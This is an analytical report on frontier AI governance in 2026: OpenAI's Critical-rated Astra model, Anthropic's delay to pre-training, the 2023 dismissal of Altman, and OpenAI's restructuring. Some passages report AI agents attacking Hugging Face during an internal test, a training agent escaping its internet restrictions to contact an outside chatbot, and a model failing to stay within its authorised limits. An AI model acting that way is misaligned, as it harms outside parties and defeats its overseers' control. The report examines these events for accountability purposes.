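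Other critics want a pause whether or not Anthropic is ahead. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) therefore proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if China refused, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind. No single company could carry out that plan, which is one reason Anthropic's argument against stopping alone has some force.

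### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

A company's decisions are better evidence of what it will do than the promises in its written policies. OpenAI made several difficult decisions in the second half of 2026.

In early August, OpenAI's internal tests of a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It delayed parts of Astra's development to strengthen the safeguards. On 1 September, after more tests, it rated Astra Critical, the first time it had given any of its models that rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a suitably equipped model at this level can find new security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended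 systems without step-by-step human direction.

Two days later, OpenAI began releasing a version of Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a group of testers would get the model's most advanced cyber abilities at first, and more defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's Astra Just Crossed A Line. Now The Rules Get More Complicated*.

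OpenAI therefore released a model with its highest danger rating, Critical, 27 days after first announcing that the model might warrant that rating. The framework permitted this, because a Critical rating requires stronger safeguards but does not forbid release. OpenAI itself made the important judgement, which was whether its safeguards were good enough.

Its training pauses, by contrast, followed failures. According to a UN scientific panel's account, summarised by Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May, before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but did not understand its wider significance. An audit revealed that significance in July, and until then a decision procedure could not help because nobody realised that a decision was needed.

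After the attack, OpenAI halted RL training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It also extended its monitoring, which added about 20 per cent to the computing it needed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Unlike a pause, the extra computing continues for as long as the company keeps the monitoring.

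On 20 September an agent in training got past the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then began the wider pause that lasted until 1 October. According to Business Standard, the company said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. This is plausible, since other developers kept working, but OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop, because another attack on an outside company would have harmed its reputation and given legislators a stronger case for regulation.

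The decision about Astra's successor is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a planned release. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. In November OpenAI said it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

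### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that he would extend the delay if the company had not made enough progress on safety and security by January. Smaller research projects continue in the meantime, and Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, in addition to dozens it had already moved. It has also set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

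The company also postponed the general release of some advanced existing models that did not meet its standards and limited the internal use of another while testing continued, as Sambad English reports in *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. But it had released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to develop more capable ones. AI already does some of the work of designing new models, and the wait gives researchers time to examine a model before Anthropic uses it for that work. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use new models this way, at least four times as long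 as Anthropic's. He could reasonably argue that a long wait puts a company at much less of a disadvantage if its competitors have to wait too.

In *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the announcement, Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know the delay had happened. No outsider saw the original November date, none will see pre-training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, because Anthropic decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities work, and some projects are both.

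The delay was also older than the headlines suggested. Tech Trenches found it in the document that Anthropic filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, where the company mentioned, among the risks to investors, that it had recently decided to delay pre-training a new model by more than a month. This makes the delay more credible, since a company can face legal action for false statements in such a document. It also means that Amodei presented the delay as a new step when Anthropic had already disclosed it.

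It is hard to tell how much the delay will hurt Anthropic. Six weeks is a substantial part of a lead that rarely exceeds a few months, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. The rise does not prove that investors welcomed the delay, because MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes the same day, and this forced many funds to buy the shares. But it does make it hard to argue that investors punished Anthropic for its caution.

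An earlier delay probably set the company back more. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of its lead of several months. This is also his own estimate, but the delay was nearly three times as long as the one he announced in November, and it kept a finished model off the market.

### Who could have said no

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for a company that claims to have its AI under control. The company must be able to name the person who made a decision, give a date and a number that somebody else can measure, and point to a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has used or tested the stop, the company should say so. The table applies the test to the decisions of 2026.

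| Decision | Named decider | Date | Number | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases Astra with restrictions | Announced in the company's name | Rated 1 September, released from 3 September | No agreed measure of "good enough" safeguards | None used on the release; access restricted |
| OpenAI pauses training | Announced in the company's name | August and September | Two weeks in August | Used by the company |
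| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced in the company's name | Reported 28 September | No new release date | Used by the company |
| Anthropic delays pre-training | Announced by Amodei | 30 November | At least six weeks, from a date that was not public | Used, by the company's account |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait | Announced by Amodei | 30 November | 14 days | Outsiders cannot yet check it |

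The companies do best at giving dates and at having used their power to stop. OpenAI does worst at naming who made a decision. Its framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or someone he appoints, but OpenAI announces decisions as "we", so readers can't tell which of them decided or whether the Safety Advisory Group disagreed. Anthropic has a named person, Amodei, who has publicly defended the delay and can be asked about it again in January.

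Both companies have published numbers, but few of them help an outsider judge a decision. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, which shows effort but is little help in estimating how many remain. Rosenbacke and colleagues would prefer a count of how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. If a company reported that its safety staff had objected to ten releases and got four changed, outsiders would have evidence that those staff had influence. A count of zero could mean that the company has excellent judgement or that its staff have given up objecting.

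A company could pass this test and still take far too much risk. For example, a named executive could approve a reckless release on a published date, after a drill in which the stop worked perfectly. The test establishes who answers for a decision, which helps when something goes wrong, but it doesn't limit the risk that person may accept.

A stop that worked in 2026 may not work under greater pressure. These cases do show that frontier companies sometimes give something up for safety. OpenAI gave up a planned launch, and Anthropic, according to Amodei, gave up part of a lead. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. The Hugging Face attack had embarrassed OpenAI, employees at both companies had called for more caution, and in September the heads of several competing companies agreed publicly that the frontier was moving too fast. A better test would be a year with no recent scandal,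 when the company badly needed money and a competitor was about to overtake it.

Outsiders influenced some of these decisions, but the companies presented all of them as their own choices. Nobody outside OpenAI ordered it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, so the case is not evidence that anyone could have forced the company to do so.

Anthropic's decision in January may be harder than the one in November. Public shareholders paid $81 billion for shares at the listing, and the company's market value has fallen from $2 trillion on the first day of trading to around $1.3 trillion. If a competitor releases a stronger model over the winter, another six-week delay will look much more damaging to the company. Amodei has said he will wait if the safeguards are not ready. If he changes his mind, only the directors have the formal power inside the company to overrule him.

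## The 2023 OpenAI leadership dispute

OpenAI's directors used this kind of power in November 2023, when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. By the following Wednesday he was running the company again, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him had lost their seats.

The board had unusually strong formal powers. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than people, benefits humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit business to raise money, capped investors' returns, and left the nonprofit's board in control. Investors could not vote the directors out. The directors chose the chief executive, and under the bylaws a majority of them could remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. OpenAI kept this arrangement until it restructured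 in 2025.

In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. Brockman was its president and chaired the board, and Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at a policy centre in Washington; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three other directors had left earlier that year and the board had not replaced them, so four votes were enough to remove Altman.

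Those departures mattered because the board had always had the power to dismiss its chief executive, but whether it would use that power depended on who its members were. In a sworn deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible while most directors were "obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

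### From dismissal to reinstatement

Sutskever gave his deposition in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the trial made public much evidence about the leadership dispute. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field) describes one document from that evidence, dated 16 November 2023, in which Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley ended Altman's employment and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive.

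On Friday 17 November, Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula One race when Sutskever told him on a video call he was fired. Altman asked how he could help, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a retelling of Karen Hao's book on OpenAI in the Chinese magazine 中国企业家杂志. The company then announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors also removed Brockman from the board. He resigned from the company within hours, and three senior researchers followed him.

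On Saturday, investors pressed for Altman's return. According to press reports that day, the directors agreed in principle to resign, then let a deadline pass. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea, but that the other directors were more supportive, and Toner seemed the most supportive. He did not know which side had approached the other. He said the talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

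On Sunday, Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. The directors refused to take Altman back. In a new statement, they said his lack of transparency had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". Murati told Nadella that she would not sign it. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

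On Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and Nadella offered jobs to any OpenAI staff. Nearly all the staff then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Reports of the final count differ slightly, but the most precise figure is 745 out of 770, or 97 per cent. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

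Overnight, Murati had wrongly predicted in a text to Altman that a letter "wouldn't matter", because the directors did not care if everyone quit. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still had a majority without Sutskever and could have kept Altman out, but on Tuesday night they agreed to a deal. Altman returned as chief executive on Wednesday 22 November. Bret Taylor, formerly of the software company Salesforce, became chair of a new board with Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay. As concessions to the old directors, Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

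### What the directors knew

Toner said in December 2023 that the aim had been to strengthen OpenAI and make it "more able to achieve its mission" (Fortune, 2023). The directors gave far more detail under oath, but nearly every witness had something at stake. Musk, who brought the case, owned a competitor. Altman was defending his job. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

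Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to board oversight, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. McCauley blamed Altman for repeated crises and said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Altman rejected this account. He called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had offered little justification beyond a claim that he had not been forthcoming, as Quartz reports.

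The most important document behind the decision was a memo by Sutskever, who believed that the board should dismiss Altman. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Altman disputes the accusations, though nobody disputes that Sutskever made them. Sutskever sent the memo only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, in a disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman heard about the discussions he would "find a way to make them disappear".

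The lawyer who questioned Sutskever called it a 52-page memo, and Sutskever agreed, but The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages. The magazine may also have counted Sutskever's separate memo about Brockman, but this is a guess.

The memo's sourcing is more troubling than its length, because most or all of the screenshots came from Murati and Sutskever checked very little of what she told him. For example, he wrote that Altman had been forced out of Y Combinator, a firm that backs start-ups, for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Sutskever named people the directors might want to talk to, but did not know whether anyone had contacted them. He testified that he has since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

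The directors had other evidence. Toner testified that their conversations with Murati were a significant factor in the decision, and Toner and McCauley had both dealt with Altman for years. The directors did not need to prove every allegation to lose confidence in him. But they should have expected people to ask how carefully they had checked their facts before dismissing a chief executive for dishonesty, and they had no good answer.

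### The safety review of GPT-4 Turbo

One allegation bears directly on how OpenAI made risk decisions. The Deployment Safety Board, the panel OpenAI shared with Microsoft, was responsible for reviewing new models before release. Four witnesses described an attempt to avoid or pre-empt that review, but their accounts do not match.

| Witness | Account | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Murati | Altman told her that the legal department had said a new model did not need the panel's review, and this was untrue | She heard it from Altman and then checked with Jason Kwon, who led the legal department |
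| McCauley | Altman wrongly said that the lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review before its launch in India | She was a director, not an employee |
| Sutskever | Altman lied to Murati about Kwon's opinion | Murati told him, and he did not ask Kwon |
| Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee | Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India, through its Bing search engine, before the panel had evaluated it | She worked at OpenAI |

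Murati is the strongest witness on what Altman said, because he said it to her. Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that she answered no when asked under oath whether he had been telling the truth. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that she also called the difference between Altman's account and Kwon's a "misalignment", a milder word that leaves some room for a misunderstanding.

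It is less clear whether any model skipped the review because of this. Sutskever admitted he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the panel, or whether Altman had wanted it to. Musk's lawyers hired David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, and asked him to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and lied about it. Schizer testified that no board should accept a chief executive who did that.

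The detail about India may come from a different incident. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Campbell spoke of an earlier model and blamed Microsoft for the release. Murati's account, as reported, does not mention India. Most likely, there were two incidents, one involving GPT-4 in Bing and a later one involving GPT-4 Turbo, and McCauley or the reporters who covered her testimony treated them as one, but the public evidence is not enough to confirm this.

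None of the four claimed the model had caused serious harm. Campbell said the version in Bing was not a great danger in itself, but OpenAI needed to set strong precedents before its models became more powerful. A review might not have caught much anyway. Lopatto reported from the trial that Toner described the panel's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

### Why the dismissal did not last

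The directors depended on Altman to tell them what the company was doing. Toner said in 2024 that they had learned on Twitter about the launch of ChatGPT (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). Shivon Zilis, who was on the board at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about not being told. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026), but her account agrees with Toner's on this point. Toner also said that Altman had misinformed the directors about the company's safety procedures and had not told them that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund.

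McCauley told the court that the nonprofit structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. Once the directors stopped trusting Altman, they turned to two of his subordinates, Sutskever and Murati. This gave them evidence that had not passed through Altman, but they now depended on Murati for information much as they had depended on him. They could have hired outside lawyers to investigate before they acted, but the investigation came only after they had lost the dispute.

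The directors also gave the public no reasons that anyone could check. "Not consistently candid" could refer to anything from a forgotten email to fraud. Murati pressed them for a fuller justification, although she knew more than almost anyone about the complaints. Staff who knew less had to decide whether to believe a vague accusation against a leader they knew. McCauley testified that the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and describing "an evil coup", though this is second-hand.

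Toner puts part of the blame on Murati. According to Toner, Murati was willing to serve as interim chief executive only if the directors made the decision look legitimate. She did not see that she could help legitimize it herself by telling staff about her own complaints. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The criticism is fair, but it also reflects badly on the directors, who made Murati central to their plan without confirming that she would defend it.

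The directors may have kept quiet to protect the executives who had complained. Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. But the directors could have described the ChatGPT launch or the start-up fund without exposing anyone, since they knew about both independently of the complaints.

Staff also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. An engineer who expected to sell $1 million of shares could have lost most of that if the company collapsed. The Information reported that Altman's removal had put the sale at risk, and it went ahead after he returned. OpenAI had capped investors' returns to keep profit from driving its decisions, but paying staff in shares gave them a financial reason to resist the board.

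The timing does not prove that staff signed for the money. Sutskever denied that he was worried about his shares, though his lawyer would not let him say what they were worth. Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". In June 2026 she said that it probably would have fallen apart if she had not acted, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's. Employees who loved the work and employees who wanted to sell their shares both had reason to save the company, so their signatures do not show which motive was stronger.

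Microsoft had no vote on the board and got little notice of the dismissal, but it had great power over the outcome. Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives* reports that Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019 and supplied the computing power for its models. Nadella's offer made resigning easier than usual, because OpenAI's staff could leave together and continue similar work with the same colleagues and leader.

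Microsoft's offer to hire everyone at OpenAI also weakened the directors' best reason for holding out. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this would be consistent with its mission. Her reply caused outrage, but in an extreme case a nonprofit's directors might serve its mission best by closing it. Sutskever accepted this in principle but thought that November 2023 was nowhere near such a case. After the offer, closing OpenAI would probably have moved the same people to an ordinary company whose directors had no duty to put safety first, so even a director who cared only about safety had a reason to give in.

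No public body had a say in Altman's removal or return. The directors did not have to show their evidence to a regulator, and no regulator could have blocked his return or held back OpenAI's models until someone had examined the complaints. No state attorney general played a public part during those five days. In Bovens's terms, the board was the forum Altman had to answer to, and it reached a judgement. It could not make the consequence last, because staff and investors could undo it, and they answered to nobody for doing so. The public heard most of the sworn testimony two and a half years later, and only because a competitor had sued.

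### The WilmerHale review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Taylor and Summers oversaw the work. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence but had been too far removed from the process to judge the investigation.

In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the lawyers' findings. The lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board. They concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but had moved hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. They also said his conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board that month, and three new directors joined.

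That conclusion is narrower than an exoneration, though people often treat it as one. Conduct that would *oblige* a board to dismiss a chief executive, such as theft, is much worse than conduct that would *allow* it to. Directors may reasonably dismiss someone because they no longer believe what he tells them. The summary leaves open whether Altman had misled the board about any particular matter, which was what outsiders most needed to know.

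OpenAI never released a written report on the investigation. The New Yorker reported that Altman later recalled the new directors being briefed orally on the details, but that someone involved disputed this. Companies have good reasons to keep some findings private, since witnesses may speak only in confidence and a published report can lead to lawsuits. But OpenAI could have published findings on the main allegations without naming witnesses. The public had to rely on a summary from the company, whose chief executive was the subject of the investigation.

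### A failure of structure, of judgement or of trust

The directors handled the dismissal badly. They had no lasting replacement ready, had not won Microsoft's support and had not prepared an explanation. Sutskever, who had pushed for the dismissal, testified that the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced". He had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way", but almost all of them were soon ready to resign. Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’* reports that Murati, despite her own complaints about Altman, said the directors' approach "caused complete and utter chaos".

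The directors had some reason to act quickly. If Sutskever was right about Altman, a slow inquiry would have given Altman time to stop it. Their majority was also fragile, since a few new appointments could have left Altman's critics in the minority again. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her from the board. But the directors could still have prepared a clear statement of reasons in secret.

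Better directors might have kept more staff on their side, but they would still have faced a pending share sale and a supplier willing to hire everyone. This is the best argument that the structure itself was at fault. McCauley had once been cautiously optimistic about a nonprofit "structured to resist pressure from investors". The structure denied investors a vote, but they could still withhold money and computing power, and the staff could still leave.

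The board retained its legal authority during the dispute. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* notes that a board, not its chief executive, is legally responsible for a company, and that serious doubts about a chief executive's candour can be grounds for dismissal. It also warns that a board that reverses itself mainly because of outside pressure will almost always lose credibility. The directors could have refused to reverse their decision, but they would then have controlled an organisation with hardly any staff.

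The 2023 dispute did not test whether OpenAI's board could stop a dangerous model, because the directors were not trying to stop a particular one. Delaying one release by three months would threaten everyone's plans much less than dismissing a popular founder would, and many employees might support the delay if they understood the danger.

Accounts differ on whether the dismissal was about safety. Press reports that week linked it to Q*, a research project on mathematical reasoning that had alarmed some staff. The former directors' testimony, as reported, focused instead on Altman's honesty. Murati described her concerns as "completely management related". In a document she shared with Altman in September 2022, she complained of constant panic, shifting priorities and decisions made behind her back, which could happen at any badly run company. In its summary of the WilmerHale review, OpenAI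 also denied that the dismissal arose from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

Murati's evidence is a good guide to her own motives, but she did not vote on the dismissal, and the directors had their own reasons. McCauley said they were worried about their ability to oversee the company at a time when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". Honesty and safety are also hard to separate neatly in a company where the board learns about risk mainly from the chief executive. If he tells the directors that a model has passed its safety review and they cannot believe him, they cannot know whether to intervene, even if he has never lied about anything dangerous.

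The dispute was mostly about honesty and management, and it mattered for safety because the board could not do its job without honest information. The board's poor handling of the dispute probably explains why so few employees sided with the directors. The staff's ability to defeat a board with full legal control had more to do with the share sale, Microsoft's offer and the lack of any public authority to which the directors could have taken their evidence.

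### The exchange in *The Economist*

Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that they had joined the board hoping OpenAI could show how a company might govern itself responsibly. They now believed that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit, and that governments had to regulate AI companies. They also warned that badly designed rules could burden smaller companies and protect the largest ones from competition.

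Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine a few days later. They rejected the former directors' account of events at OpenAI and cited the WilmerHale review, which they said had found that safety concerns did not require replacing Altman. They wrote that they had found him highly forthcoming during six months of almost daily contact with the company. They also played down the launch of ChatGPT, describing it as a research project built on a model already available for more than eight months.

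That last point is reasonable when it comes to the model's danger, and a board need not approve every new use of an existing system. But ChatGPT transformed OpenAI's business, and directors who learn of such a launch from social media have reason to wonder what else they have missed.

Both pairs had a personal stake in the argument. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had lost them their board seats, and they were generalising from one company with an unusual structure and, by Sutskever's account, an inexperienced board. But boards at other frontier companies could face similar pressure, because those companies also pay staff in shares and need enormous amounts of money and computing power.

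Taylor and Summers were defending the company they now oversaw, and they relied on a review that readers could not see. Their reply mainly addressed whether Altman deserved the old board's distrust. Even if he did not deserve it, Toner and McCauley could still be right that a board cannot hold out against a company's staff and investors. Altman's six months of candour are some evidence about him, but they do little to show what the new directors could do if he or a successor stopped telling them the truth.

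## Changes to company structure since 2023

OpenAI's board had the formal power to remove Sam Altman in 2023, but it could not make his removal last. OpenAI has since replaced the structure that gave its nonprofit directors full control, and Anthropic has designed a share structure that gives its founders just over half of the votes on important matters. Each company has a body that is supposed to put the company's mission ahead of profit. OpenAI's can halt the release of a model, while Anthropic's elects directors.

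### OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of its business. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity working on health care, education and science. Two state attorneys general, who supervise charities, could have gone to court to block the plan: Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta in California, where it has its headquarters. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed the plan after both attorneys general pressed it to.

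In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose a revised plan in return for about twenty commitments, which the California Attorney General (2025) recorded in a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI also signed. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special "Class N" shares in OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. As long as the Foundation keeps these shares, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell most of the business.

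Investors also gained a power they had lacked in 2023. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that shareholders can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Investors angry about a delayed model could therefore dismiss three of nine directors in a year. The Foundation would choose the replacements, but the remaining six directors might feel pressure to avoid being dismissed too.

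On most matters, the company's directors balance the mission against shareholders' returns, as directors of any public benefit corporation do. On "safety and security issues" they must consider only the mission. The change is a large retreat from the old structure, under which the mission came first in every decision, but it keeps the mission first where a mistake could do the most harm.

OpenAI has not said publicly what counts as a safety and security issue. For example, executives might want to bring a release forward by two weeks to get ahead of a competitor, which would shorten final testing. The directors may consider the revenue only if they treat this as a scheduling issue rather than a safety issue. Lobbying against a safety law is another unclear case, and Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not clearly covering it.

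The SSC's chair cannot be a director of the company. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a model's release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds and the chief executive wants to launch it.

The SSC's power over training and internal use is less clear. The memorandum gives the committee oversight of "model development and deployment" and a right to approve company actions that relate to safety, but release is the only activity it expressly allows the committee to halt. This matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal test. A contract between the Foundation and the company and a September 2024 board resolution might settle the question, but neither is public.

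### What the attorneys general can do

The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, or to a reduction in the rights of its special shares. It must also give notice of any material change to the SSC's authority. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. A court in San Francisco decides any disputes between the two sides about the memorandum.

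These terms are much better suited to protecting OpenAI's structure than to judging a particular model. If OpenAI tried to abolish the SSC, the attorney general would have time to hire advisers and go to court. He may hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review the corporate changes that require notice. He gets no advance notice of a model release, so if the SSC approved a dangerous model, he might not learn of it until after the release.

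The attorneys general also have older powers over charities. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, because its members would have breached their duty to the mission. This threat is useful, but proving a breach would require evidence of why the members decided as they did, and most of that evidence would be inside OpenAI.

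Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Voters in Delaware, a state of about a million people, elect her. She has more democratic legitimacy than a company director, but the people of India or Brazil had no part in choosing her.

California also has an interest in keeping OpenAI in the state. The memorandum's opening pages mention thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state's economy, and its first listed commitment is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California. The official who has to enforce the agreement would therefore be hurt politically if the company left, though this does not show that Bonta was too lenient.

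### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation's power to remove the company's directors is a weak check if the directors would have to remove themselves. When the restructuring took effect, everyone on the Foundation's board also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the SSC. OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap as a way to keep the mission and commercial success together and to avoid "fragmented governance". Separate boards could quarrel or duplicate work, but a body that oversees another has to be able to disagree with it, and the same nine people are unlikely to overrule their own decisions.

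In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed two more people to both boards: David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked the appointments to a possible stock market listing in 2027. Nubank and BNY are both OpenAI customers.

The attorneys general had given the OpenAI Foundation until late October 2026 to have a second director who sits only on its board. On 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote. His appointment met the Delaware condition, which requires two separate directors. The California text differs slightly, requiring "at least one current" Foundation director besides the chair, which could mean that someone already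 on both boards in 2025 had to give up their seat on the company's. On that reading a newcomer would not count, though one who has never been a director of the company is arguably more independent.

Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, until 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. OpenAI gave him a seat on its safety committee, which few companies do for someone who has just criticised them this way. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. He has agreed to stay out of all its model evaluations and out of anything there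 that concerns OpenAI, so the government loses some of his expertise.

Apart from Kolter and Christiano, every member of the SSC still sits on both boards. The mission-only rule reduces this conflict by requiring them to ignore shareholders' interests on safety in either role. But the Foundation itself benefits financially from OpenAI's growth. It received shares worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and it will get more if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC towards speed. Such a bias would be harder to notice because a charity that wants money for curing diseases has an honest reason to want OpenAI to grow.

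### The SSC's record

The best public evidence that the SSC uses its power comes from Kolter's testimony in Musk v. Altman in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more data had delayed others. The SSC is not publicly known to have stopped a model permanently, or to have overruled a chief executive who was determined to go ahead. Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back on the committee's requests, so his testimony does not show what would happen if someone resisted an order.

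Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed how well OpenAI had kept its commitments. The campaign had opposed the restructuring, and its assessment came from lawyers and advocates at two groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, so it is a critic's account. It was nevertheless willing to give OpenAI credit. Of twenty commitments, it judged the company compliant on five, including the SSC's power to halt releases, and presumed compliance on eight more for which there was little public evidence either way. It called three "potentially noncompliant":

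- the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety and security;
- the duty to give the Foundation enough staff and resources;
- the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent.

The complaint about independence is based on directors' business ties. The campaign counted six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time as having commercial links to OpenAI or its market, although only Altman was employed by the company. The memorandum lets the company's own board decide whether such a link compromises a director's judgement.

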